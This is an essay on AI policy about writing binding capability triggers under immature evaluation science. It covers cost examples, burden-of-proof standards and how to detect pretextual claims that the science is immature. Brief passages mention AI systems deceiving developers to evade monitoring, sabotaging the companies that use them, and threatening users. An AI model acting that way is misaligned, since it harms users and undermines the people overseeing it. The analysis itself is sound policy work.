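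Gans was mostly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which governments can respond to once they appear. His reasoning applies poorly to biological weapons, where people may learn about the harm only through a catastrophe. It also relies on people learning about AI by using it, which is a reason to release models. The argument for early triggers is that people learn about a test by making a rule depend on it, which can be true even if Gans is wrong about adoption.

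*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. The paper assumes that a developer cannot scale a technology back down, knows at least as much as the regulator, and gives too little weight to harms or too much to large gains. It proves that a regulator who is unsure what the developer knows or wants gets the best worst-case result from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the developer may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. A developer that stays below the cap does so to keep its options open in case of bad news, which also benefits society. Among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon midway.

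An adaptive speed limit binds from the start and changes as people learn, much as advocates of early triggers propose, but it need not be strict at first. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, and that policy action may still not be warranted. They leave open where the limit should be and how to monitor it. They assume the regulator can see how far the developer has scaled the technology. A real regulator would have to measure this, which can be difficult, as METR's dispute with Anthropic over the pace of its research shows.

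### A worked example

None of these models shows how accurate a test of an individual AI system must be before a rule should depend on it. A simpler calculation can show this, but its numbers are all invented for illustration.

Suppose that safeguards for one model cost 1 and avert harm of 50 if the model is dangerous, which has probability p. The available test catches 60 percent of dangerous models and also flags 30 percent of harmless ones. A legislator can require safeguards for no models, for every model, or only for models that the test flags. The average cost per model is:

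- **Never require:** 50p
- **Always require:** 1
- **Trigger:** 0.6p + 0.3(1 − p) + 0.4p × 50 = 0.3 + 20.3p

The trigger's cost is the cost of safeguards for every model it flags, dangerous or harmless, plus the harm from the dangerous models it misses. This total is less than the cost of never requiring safeguards if 0.3 + 20.3p < 50p, which holds when p is above about 1.0 percent. It is less than the cost of always requiring them if 0.3 + 20.3p < 1, which holds when p is below about 3.4 percent. The trigger therefore costs the least of the three rules only when p is between these values.

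A better test, which catches 90 percent of dangerous models and flags 10 percent of harmless ones, has an average cost of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) + 0.1p × 50 = 0.1 + 5.8p. It costs less than never requiring safeguards if p is above 0.1/44.2, or about 0.2 percent, and less than always requiring them if p is below 0.9/5.8, or about 15.5 percent.

| Average cost per model | p = 0.5% | p = 2% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
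| Never require | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Always require | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trigger with the 60/30 test | 0.40 | 0.71 | 1.32 |
| Trigger with the 90/10 test | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

A poor test weakens the case for a conditional rule, but it does not always mean legislators should wait. If p is 0.5 percent, the 60/30 trigger costs more than having no rule. If p is 5 percent, it costs more than requiring safeguards for every model, so the legislator should drop the condition and keep the requirement. With no test, an unconditional requirement is worthwhile whenever p is above 2 percent. As the test gets worse, the range of p in which the trigger is the best option narrows toward 2 percent, and it disappears when the test flags dangerous and harmless models equally often.

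A drafter can also change the threshold on a poor test. Suppose a lower threshold made the 60/30 test catch 95 percent of dangerous models but flag 80 percent of harmless ones. The trigger would then cost 0.8 + 2.65p, less than either unconditional rule when p is between about 1.7 and 7.5 percent. This is close to a rule-out standard, under which safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the capability is absent. Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude Opus 4.

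False alarms also matter less under the costs assumed here, because a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 50. In the earlier example of 40 models, two of them dangerous, a test that caught 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the others gave four false alarms for every correct one. A trigger based on that test would still be the best rule, with an average cost of about 0.49, compared with 1 for always requiring safeguards and 2.5 for never requiring them. The calculation leaves out any loss of trust in the rule.

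### Adding a lock-in cost

A rule adopted early may be hard to correct later, and the resulting loss is its lock-in cost. A legislator can compare this with the other costs by dividing it among the models that would go without a rule during the wait. Suppose that waiting would take a year, in which developers release 40 models. Suppose also that an early rule has a one-in-four chance of being badly designed, and that a bad rule wastes 20 units a year for four years before lawmakers fix it. The expected loss is 0.25 × 20 × 4 = 20 units, or 0.5 per model.

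With this addition, the 60/30 trigger costs 0.8 + 20.3p, which is less than the cost of having no rule only if p is above 0.8/29.7, or about 2.7 percent. If waiting would take two years, the same lock-in cost would be spread over 80 models, and the trigger would cost less than waiting if p is above about 1.9 percent.

An unconditional requirement can get locked in too. If its lock-in cost is the same as the trigger's, the trigger still beats it below 3.4 percent, so the trigger is the best rule only between 2.7 and 3.4 percent. If the unconditional requirement has no lock-in cost, the 60/30 trigger is never the best choice, because above 2 percent an unconditional requirement already beats having no rule. The actual lock-in cost is probably between these two cases, because a law that covers every model doesn't name a test that can become outdated, but companies will still adapt to it and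 lobby over it. Drafters can reduce the lock-in cost of either kind of rule, for example by adding an expiry date.

### Letting the test improve

So far the test has stayed the same. Now suppose that there are two models in succession, one released during the wait and one afterwards. Under an early trigger, the regulator uses the 60/30 test on the first model and pays the lock-in cost once. Experience with the rule improves the test to 90/10 in time for the second model. The total cost is

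0.8 + 20.3p + 0.1 + 5.8p = 0.9 + 26.1p

If the legislator waits, the first model has no safeguards. If the test also fails to improve without a rule, the second model faces a 60/30 trigger, and the total cost is

50p + 0.3 + 20.3p = 0.3 + 70.3p

The early trigger costs less than waiting if p is above 0.6/44.2, or about 1.4 percent. Without learning, the threshold would be about twice as high, at 2.7 percent. But this comparison assumes that the test improves only if a rule is in force. If ordinary research would have produced the 90/10 test by the same date, the threshold is still 2.7 percent.

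Applying the rule could also make the test worse if developers learn to produce low scores. Suppose the test catches only 40 percent of dangerous models by the time of the second model, while a legislator who waited would still have a 60/30 test. The early trigger then beats waiting only above about 4.0 percent. But if developers would start gaming the test as soon as any rule took effect, waiting would only postpone the problem.

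The table gives the range for each case. Any lock-in cost applies to both early rules. In the cases with two models, the alternative is to require safeguards for the first model unconditionally and then use whichever rule has the lower cost with an unimproved test.

| Case | Trigger beats waiting if p is above | Trigger beats an unconditional requirement if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 60/30 test | 1.0% | 3.4% |
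| 90/10 test | 0.2% | 15.5% |
| 60/30 test with lock-in cost of 0.5 | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| Same, but use improves the test to 90/10 | 1.4% | 6.1% |
| Same, but gaming worsens the test to 40/30 | 4.0% | 2.3% |

In the last case, the trigger is never the best rule. Anthropic's experience with its voluntary policy does not show which of the last two cases is more realistic for a binding rule.

### Which inputs are guesses

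All of the inputs are partly guesses, but some are easier to estimate than others. A developer can estimate the cost of safeguards from its own spending, though it has a reason to exaggerate. Evaluators can sometimes estimate how often a test misses a given effect, as researchers did for the novice laboratory trial. Nobody has a comparable record for estimating p or the harm that safeguards would avert.

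The best rule depends heavily on how much harm safeguards avert. If they avert 500 instead of 50, the original 60/30 trigger is best only for p between about 0.10 and 0.35 percent, and above that range requiring safeguards for every model is best. If safeguards work only half the time and so avert 25, the range rises to about 2.0 to 6.8 percent. Someone especially averse to catastrophe would treat the harm as larger than its average value, which favors stronger rules at lower probabilities.

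The cost of the response matters just as much. Suppose the trigger requires a halt that costs 20 and averts the same harm of 50. With the 60/30 test, the trigger beats doing nothing only if more than a quarter of the models are dangerous. When the response costs 1, that threshold is about 1 percent.

Because p is so uncertain, it matters how much the choice depends on it. Suppose one legislator thinks 0.5 percent of models are dangerous and another thinks 10 percent. If they have only the 60/30 test and ignore lock-in, the first should prefer to wait and the second should want safeguards for every model. If they have the 90/10 test, both should support the trigger. A better test can therefore help people who disagree about the danger agree on a rule, even before it has caught a dangerous model.

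## Telling an honest claim of immaturity from a pretext

Legislators have to rely on other people to tell them how inaccurate the tests are, and many of those people would gain or lose from the rule. A developer that says the science is too immature to support a trigger may be right. It may also oppose any trigger because it would lose revenue, and cite immaturity because that is a more respectable objection.

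### The case for suspicion

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue for suspicion of calls to wait for better evidence. They accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that demanding strong proof before adopting any kind of rule can prevent governments from getting the evidence they are supposed to wait for.

In the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industry interests promoted research that cast doubt on the harm, then argued publicly that there was too little evidence to act yet. Some fossil fuel companies did this even though their internal reports anticipated severe damage. S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run such a campaign and later turned against it. He wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".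 "Always" is too strong, since scientists with no commercial interest also ask for proof, but Green knew how his own industry had used the demand.

Much of the evidence about AI also comes from companies that a rule would bind. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched it but never published a report that could have helped other researchers learn what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly warn companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A company with no duty to keep such records therefore has a reason not to create them.

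Academic researchers are not fully independent of the industry either. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88 percent of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. The figure includes ties that ended long ago, so it does not show that any particular finding is wrong. But a legislator cannot assume that a paper is disinterested because it comes from a university.

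Some gaps in the evidence have nothing to do with anyone's interests. For example, a record without disasters is weak evidence about the risk of a rare one. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues note that those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

They conclude that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not necessarily a decisive one. But it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. A crude compute threshold that catches the wrong company causes some unnecessary paperwork if the rule requires the company to register a model, but a much greater loss if the rule blocks the model's release.

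Casper and colleagues propose 15 process measures and answer two objections to them. The first is that the measures are burdensome. They reply that leading developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding ones. The second is that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules. They say this could happen, but only if policymakers conclude from the reports that stricter rules are needed. However, not all 15 measures are light burdens. One would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its peers, which could turn common practice into a standard that every developer has to meet.

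A binding capability trigger is a substantive rule because it requires safeguards or a halt. Their argument therefore implies that a legislator may have a legitimate reason to postpone one. Their charge of counterproductive delay applies to people who say the tests are too immature for a trigger and also oppose the reporting that would help improve the tests.

### Statements from 1965, 1990 and 2024

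To show how familiar the rhetoric is, Casper and colleagues print three statements with the identifying words removed and ask readers to guess which came from the AI debate. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Fred Singer argued in 1990 that the scientific base was "too uncertain to justify drastic action" on the climate. In an August 2024 letter to Governor Newsom about SB 1047, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress acknowledged that the risks might justify a precaution in the bill, but wrote that "current evidence suggests otherwise".

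The missing words matter, even though the statements sound alike. Lofgren had used almost the same passage in a letter a week earlier, where it was about models whose developers publish the weights. She supported it with a federal report from the previous month that examined the question and advised the government to monitor such models rather than restrict them.

The evidence also differed. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so the doctor was resisting an existing finding. Nobody had a comparable finding about AI and mass casualties in 2024. Casper and colleagues warn readers against drawing conclusions about advocates of evidence-based policy from quotations out of context, and this difference in evidence shows why the warning applies to their own comparison.

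### Undisclosed company ties

They also criticize the 2024 paper in which Bommasani and colleagues called for evidence-based policy. The paper listed only universities and research institutes as affiliations, but five of its seventeen authors also had roles in companies that AI rules might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and World Labs.

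In October 2024 the group added a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the paper gave their personal views. The note did not name the people or the companies, so Casper and colleagues still considered the conflicts undisclosed. The same seventeen people published together again in July 2025 and this time disclosed company roles, including Fei-Fei Li's at World Labs and Ion Stoica's at Databricks and Anyscale.

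Policymakers should have had this information from the start. The information does not make the recommendations wrong, and some of them would have burdened the companies. The group thought transparency requirements would help researchers analyze risk, and it suggested a registry of capable models and a system for reporting harmful incidents. But it left most of the details for further study, which a company hoping for delay could also have accepted.

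### Five questions for the claimant

A decision-maker can't observe motives but can check conduct, and can ask the claimant to answer most of the following questions in writing.

*What evidence would be enough, and by when?* An honest scientist may not know when the evidence will arrive, but should be able to describe what would change their mind. Transformer argued that people committed to evidence-based rules should name concrete triggers for action. A useful answer might be a biology test that misses no more than one dangerous model in ten, with results due by the end of 2028. The 2024 academic paper instead set four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks and research on how much AI adds to each. Casper and colleagues found these too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had met them, and thought an existing database of AI risks might already satisfy the first.

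A claim of immaturity is more likely to be honest if the claimant supports rules and funding that would produce the missing evidence. Funding alone is a weak sign of good faith. Hiscott notes that the tobacco industry spent heavily for decades on producing evidence that cast doubt on the harm from smoking. A decision-maker should therefore ask who controls the research and who can publish it. Support for a duty to disclose test results, or to let outsiders run their own tests, is a stronger sign because the claimant cannot choose which results become public.

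*Does the claimant rely on the same tests when they are convenient?* A company may advertise a model's scores, or cite them as grounds for releasing it, and then tell a regulator that such scores mean little. Hiscott mentions reporting that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a benchmark, different from the one it released. A company that did this would evidently believe the score mattered to someone. But some tests can only clear weak models, so a company can use a low score for that purpose and still deny, without contradiction, that a high score shows danger. The company is inconsistent only if it relies on the test for the same purpose, and in the same range of scores, for which it calls the test unreliable.

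One test is whether the claimant raises the standard once someone meets it. Checking this requires a record of what the claimant said earlier. There can be good reasons to raise a standard, such as discovering that a benchmark's answers had leaked into training data. Raising it is more suspicious if the claimant finds a flaw only after seeing the result, or if every revision postpones the rule.

*Does the objection fit the response actually proposed?* Someone can doubt that a test could justify a halt and still accept a duty to report its results. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush*, found a similar mismatch in objections to SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. Critics complained that terms were vague, state regulators lacked resources and penalties would hurt small firms more than large ones. Salib replied that these objections would apply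 to any law. He thought opponents should describe a better bill and give reasons to expect a legislature to pass it. He also considered these critics, who include Ball and Frazier, among the most honest writers on the subject, so an objection can be too general without being dishonest.

### Zoe Lofgren and SB 1047

On 7 August 2024, Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to state senator Scott Wiener, who introduced SB 1047. In the letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she called the science of AI safety "still in its infancy". She wrote that the bill would make developers liable under guidance that did not yet exist, and that no standardized evaluation could confirm with confidence that a system could cause the harms the bill covered. She and seven colleagues repeated the point to Newsom on 15 August, according to Roll Call's *Members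 of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) pointed to detailed draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and to testing commitments that large developers had made at a summit in Seoul. He argued that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for completely clear standards. Lofgren was right that the evaluations were immature, as evaluators' continuing problems in 2026 confirm. But she overstated the lack of guidance, since NIST had already published a draft.

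Her support for better measurement is good evidence of sincerity. In 2024 she cosponsored a bill to create an AI center at NIST. The center's first purpose, according to the bill text published by U.S. Congress, is to advance the "measurement science" of AI safety and reliability. FedScoop reports that she complained the bill "significantly underfunds" this work. The committee passed the bill on 11 September 2024, the last action listed on House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024).

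She also distinguished between parts of SB 1047. After the state assembly amended it, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still opposed the bill as a whole, but they wrote to the assembly's speaker that they supported its whistleblower protections and its new public reporting requirements. As an alternative for chemical and biological weapons, they proposed federal rules to control the physical tools needed to make them. Such rules would not address cyberattacks, which SB 1047 also covered.

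She does less well on the other questions. She doesn't say in any of these three letters what evidence would be enough for a law like SB 1047, or when she expected it. Her first letter asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study. She also treated the lack of scientific evidence of mass casualties as a sign that the risk was hypothetical, but that lack isn't reassuring if, as she maintained, evaluations were too poor to confirm the risk.

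Her objection fits the bill's liability provisions, because a developer might have had to defend its precautions in court without an accepted test to point to. It fits the duties to test a model and publish a plan much less well. She also objected that developers would have to build in a shutdown switch that could disable products based on their models. Wiener answered that this duty ended once a model left the developer's possession.

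When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren repeated that rules should follow empirical data and added that the federal government should handle the issue, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Better tests would not have removed this second objection, which applies even to a well-measured state trigger.

There is no sign that she changed her standard in August 2024, since the amendments did not improve evaluations. Her allies' later actions are a partial check on the group's sincerity. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* describes how Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, urged members who had sought the veto to lead on the provisions they had said they supported.

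Scott Peters, who signed the August letter, supported a federal draft in June 2026 that would place binding duties on large frontier developers, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would also override state laws on model development for three years. His support suggests that he cared more about who regulates, and with what kind of duty, than about whether evaluation science had matured. Saxena reported that the draft's frontier safety provisions became a separate bill, which was still waiting for a committee hearing in mid-September. By then, California had gone ahead with a different law.

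Business groups quickly took up Lofgren's claim. Two days after her letter, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) issued a statement repeating her sentence about guidance that did not yet exist, but it left out a few words, which made it seem that NIST itself did not exist. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited her letter in its own letter to Newsom. Lofgren's work on measurement is evidence only of her own sincerity, and the groups' use of her claim doesn't count against it.

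### Anthropic's statement on evaluation science

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the science of model evaluation "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers". It wrote this when announcing the policy that dropped its commitment to pause, so it had an obvious interest in making the claim.

Anthropic explained its difficulty with biological risk in enough detail for outsiders to examine. Others have had similar difficulties, including METR with GPT-5.6 Sol and the researchers who ran the novice laboratory trial.

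Anthropic has supported several ways of getting better evidence. It helped with a laboratory trial and, like OpenAI and Google, endorsed the 2024 bill for a measurement center at NIST. Its new policy gives outside reviewers access, in some circumstances, to risk reports with few or no redactions, and Anthropic said it was already running pilot reviews although its models did not yet require them. However, the company redacted much of the reasoning behind METR's later estimate of how much AI had sped up its research, which limited what the public could check.

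The company did not say in the announcement what result would settle the question or when researchers might obtain one. Two weeks earlier, it had placed Claude Opus 4.6 below its threshold for automated AI research, based on an assessment that it admitted was partly subjective. This shows that the company was willing to act on a doubtful assessment when the result allowed it to continue, though the two positions do not quite contradict each other.

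Whether Anthropic moved the bar is open to dispute. It replaced the pause requirement before its models had clearly reached the levels that would have triggered it, and it has redefined the research threshold several times. But in November it declared that it had met the latest version of that threshold. A company determined to keep the bar out of reach would have avoided that declaration, though by then making it no longer risked a halt.

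The company also drew different conclusions from the same uncertainty. It adopted the affordable ASL-3 safeguards despite its doubts, but gave uncertainty as one reason for dropping the much more expensive pause. The difference in cost makes this defensible, but a company that cared only about revenue might have done the same, so this behavior isn't enough to determine the company's motive.

A decision-maker might ask what Anthropic would have done with perfect tests. Two other reasons it gave for the change were an anti-regulatory political climate and safeguards that a single company might find impossible to implement. Both would have remained even if a test had proved its models dangerous, so better evaluation alone would probably not have preserved the pause.

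Anthropic called effective government engagement on AI safety "both necessary and achievable", and it has since circulated a draft law that would let a judge block a model. An opponent of binding triggers can quote Anthropic on the state of the science, but the company did not conclude that governments should wait.

### Interests on both sides

Someone with a financial interest in a claim can still be right. Developers know more than anyone else about how their tests fail, so a regulator who ignored them would lose much of the best information about the tests. The tobacco analogy is also limited because, as Hiscott points out, some leaders of AI companies publicly stress the dangers of their own products, while tobacco companies tried to play down the dangers of theirs.

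Hiscott describes a cynical view that AI executives exaggerate the risks so that regulators will depend on them for guidance, which would give the industry more control over its own oversight. Lofgren and Eshoo had a related worry that if only a few large firms had to comply with SB 1047, those firms might influence the regulatory process to protect their power.

Overconfidence in tests can be as self-serving as doubt about them. A developer that calls its evaluations reliable can use a low score to justify a release. An evaluator can sell more tests when a law requires them, and a legislator who has promised a trigger has a reason to believe the available test is good enough. Anyone who says a measure is ready should be able to name a result that would show it isn't, and should support outside checks that might produce that result.

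A decision-maker who suspects a pretext has reason to discount the claimant's unsupported assertions and ask for the underlying data. But exposing a pretext does not improve the test, because its error rates are the same whether or not the claimant is sincere.

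## Writing a provisional trigger

A legislator who wants to bind developers now must base the rule on a test with known faults. That means choosing an indicator, deciding whether an unclear result counts for or against the developer, setting a margin for error, and matching the response to the strength of the evidence. These choices affect one another. For example, a cruder indicator is acceptable if the response is milder.

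In his *Sketch*, Karnofsky reserved triggers for safeguards that are expensive or take a lot of preparation. Developers can adopt quick, cheap safeguards as soon as a risk seems somewhat plausible, so some dangers don't need a trigger. He also looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk much more broadly, starting at $1 billion in property damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, in a single incident. That is a reasonable level for a reporting duty, but a drafter considering a halt should probably aim closer to Karnofsky's figures.

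### Choosing the indicator

Legislators have mostly chosen training compute as the trigger. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ and reserve the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual group revenue.

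The way regulators count operations also matters. The EU total includes computing power used to generate synthetic training data, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer could therefore calculate different totals for the same model under EU and California rules.

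New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Salib defended spending thresholds because very few start-ups have nine-figure computing budgets, and those that do can probably afford to write a safety plan. The final law replaced spending with revenue, which is easier to look up. But a well-funded start-up can spend billions on training before it sells anything, and it escapes the heavier duties in the meantime. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal, would close this gap by covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research and development exceeds $1 billion.

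Many critics object that compute is a poor proxy for risk, and in 2024 o1-mini, a small model, had already outperformed larger ones. A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. If they became three times as efficient every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. Developers can also avoid the threshold through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the final version leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require another law.

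*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* accepts this criticism but argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well. SB 53 lists three properties that California officials must consider when recommending changes to its definitions: developers should be able to tell as early as possible whether the law covers them, the determination should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. Compute does well on early notice and simplicity, since developers plan large training runs in advance, and fairly well on verification, since large runs leave records of chips and electricity. A capability test can't give early notice, because nobody can run it until the model exists. Compute is therefore a good way to decide which developers must test their models and report the results, but it is too crude to decide which ones must stop.

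Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate individual models below the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Its criteria include the number of parameters, the training data and the number of registered users, as Pinsent Masons notes. California has no equivalent power. Legislators narrowed SB 53 to exclude models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust its definitions by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The legislature would have to amend the law to cover a small model that proved dangerous.

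A capability test comes closest to measuring what legislators fear. Karnofsky suggested that evaluators first describe a limit eval, the hardest feasible test, and then look for cheaper tasks that any model would have to manage to pass it. Passing these cheaper tasks proves little, so they are more useful for lifting a requirement than for imposing one.

Incidents are more convincing than test scores, but they come late, and their usefulness as triggers depends on how the drafter defines them. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic's framework would count any unauthorized removal of the weights. That definition is better for a trigger because it lets the regulator act before anyone uses the stolen weights. SB 53 does include one kind of near miss. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring,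 outside a test designed to elicit deception, that can be an incident even if nobody is hurt. The developer must report most incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

The remaining option is expert judgement. Anthropic relies on it heavily in its current Responsible Scaling Policy because it cannot say in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company recommends that developers argue for the safety of their systems and that independent bodies judge the arguments, but it admits that people may disagree widely about what makes a good argument. Experts can consider evidence that no test covers, but developers will find the experts' decisions hard to predict. Drafters can make these decisions more predictable by listing what the experts must consider, as the EU does, or by requiring written reasons.

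| Indicator | When it is available | Who can check it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute or spending | Before training | A regulator with access to company records | Registration, testing and reporting |
| Capability test | After training | An evaluator with full access to the model | Safeguards and security |
| Incident | After harm or a near miss | A regulator, if reporting is compulsory | Emergency limits on use |
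| Expert judgement | At any time | Anyone who can see the reasoning | Coverage of models that the other indicators miss |

### Who bears the doubt

The drafter has to decide what happens to a model when tests show neither safety nor danger. A rule-in standard lets the developer proceed until someone shows that the model has the capability, while a rule-out standard requires the developer to show first that it doesn't.

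OpenAI has used a rule-out standard voluntarily. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as having "High" biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards anyway. In February 2026 it did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it launched with a High classification in that field. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

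The most serious case so far is GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached Critical, the highest cybersecurity level in its framework, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. It placed the model at Critical on 1 September. A company that had waited for a positive finding would have gone without those controls for 25 days. But OpenAI made both decisions itself, so the case doesn't show how a company would behave if a regulator applied the standard and the company disagreed.

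The main argument for a rule-out standard is that the developer controls the evidence. It has the model, the training records and the money for better tests. Under a rule-out standard, doubt counts against the developer, so it will want a test good enough to clear a harmless model. If doubt counted in its favor, it would have no reason to resolve the doubt and might even prefer a weak test.

Opponents reply that nobody can prove a negative, so a rule-out standard will eventually catch every model. This is correct, and the earlier worked example shows when it happens. Let p be the share of models that are dangerous, s the chance that the test flags a dangerous model, and f the chance that it flags a harmless one. If the test does not flag a model, the chance that the model is dangerous anyway is

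(1 − s)p / ((1 − s)p + (1 − f)(1 − p))

In that example, safeguards cost 1 and averted a harm of 50, so they were worth applying to any model with more than a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. Suppose the rule exempts a model only if that chance is below 2 percent after testing. With the 60/30 test, no model can qualify for an exemption once p exceeds about 3.4 percent, whatever its test result. With the 90/10 test, the limit is about 15.5 percent. As AI systems become more capable, p will presumably rise past both figures.

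At these same points, requiring safeguards for every model became cheaper than using the trigger. A rule-out standard that catches every model therefore produces the result a legislator should want, provided that the response costs little compared with the harm. But the same standard would be far too strict for a halt. If a halt cost 20 and averted the same harm of 50, it would be worthwhile only for a model with more than a 40 percent chance of being dangerous. Tying a halt to the 2 percent standard would stop every model once p passed 15.5 percent, when more than four in five would still be harmless.

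Anthropic's policy offers developers another way to meet the burden. For AI systems that might sabotage the company using them, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that sabotage leading to a later catastrophe will not happen. At first the argument can be simple and rest mainly on what the systems cannot do. When that becomes hard to show, the developer can rely instead on restrictions, monitoring, and evidence about how the systems behave. Under a rule like this, a model with good enough safeguards could be released even if evaluators could never show that it lacked the dangerous capability. The regulator would then need a way to test the safeguards. That is also difficult, but evaluators can at least attack them and record which attacks succeed.

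Part of the objection still holds, because if every new model is High, staff and regulators can no longer use the classification to identify which models need the most attention. At that point the legislature should make the safeguards a general requirement and save the trigger for a more dangerous capability.

### Setting the margin

"Rule out" also needs a definition, because no developer can comply if it means certainty. A drafter can instead specify how much measurement error the rule must allow for, and American wildlife law has a formula for this.

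The Marine Mammal Protection Act limits how many animals people may kill by accident, mostly in fishing nets. Nobody can count whales or dolphins exactly. Since 1994 the law has used a quantity called potential biological removal (PBR), the number of deaths a population can bear each year while still reaching or staying at a healthy size:

PBR = N_min × ½R_max × F

N_min is a cautious estimate of the population, R_max is the highest rate at which it can grow in a year, and F is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1. The National Marine Fisheries Service normally sets N_min at the 20th percentile of the estimate, so there is roughly an 80 percent chance that the true population is larger. If the best estimate is N and its coefficient of variation (the standard error divided by the estimate) is CV, then

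N_min = N / exp(0.842 × √ln(1 + CV²))

Suppose the best estimate is 10,000 animals, R_max is 0.04 and F is 0.5. A precise survey with a CV of 0.2 gives an N_min of about 8,460, and the limit is 8,460 × 0.02 × 0.5, or about 85 deaths a year. A poor survey with a CV of 0.8 gives an N_min of about 5,530 and a limit of about 55. The poor survey leaves the fishery with about 30 fewer permitted deaths a year, so the fishery has a reason to support better surveys. Officials also did not have to wait for good surveys before setting a limit.

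The recovery factor covers errors that do not show up in the survey's own statistics, such as a consistent overcount or unreported deaths. Paul Wade, a biologist at the fisheries service, tested the formula on simulated populations with such errors. He found that a factor of 0.5 kept the limit safe under plausible errors.

A drafter could apply the same idea to METR's time horizon. Suppose a rule required safeguards for models with a horizon of at least 16 hours. If the regulator used METR's central estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol would stay below the threshold at 11.3 hours, with cheating counted as failure. If it used the upper end of the 95 percent interval, 40 hours, the safeguards would apply. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an upper end of just under six hours, would be exempt in both cases.

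The next table shows the central estimate at which the 16-hour rule would start to apply. It uses the relative precision of METR's two measurements and assumes the errors roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 80th percentile corresponds to the 20th percentile in the marine mammal formula, because here the cautious choice is a high estimate instead of a low one.

| Precision of the measurement | Central estimate | 80th percentile | Upper end of 95% interval |
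|---|---|---|---|
| As for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (upper end 2.2 times the estimate) | 16 hours | 11.5 hours | 7.4 hours |
| As for GPT-5.6 Sol (upper end 3.5 times the estimate) | 16 hours | 9.3 hours | 4.5 hours |

Under the strictest reading, better measurement would raise the effective threshold from 4.5 to 7.4 hours. A developer with a model at six hours could then escape the safeguards by helping evaluators measure it more precisely. The rule's arithmetic therefore creates the incentive that advocates of early triggers hope for.

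The choice of percentile can determine whether a rule covers a real model. Suppose a rule covered models that at least double a novice's chance of success in the laboratory. The models in the novice trial would exceed that threshold if the rule used the upper end of the interval, 2.62, but fall just below it if the rule used the 80th percentile, roughly 1.85. A drafter should therefore decide how much doubt to tolerate before seeing which models each choice would cover.

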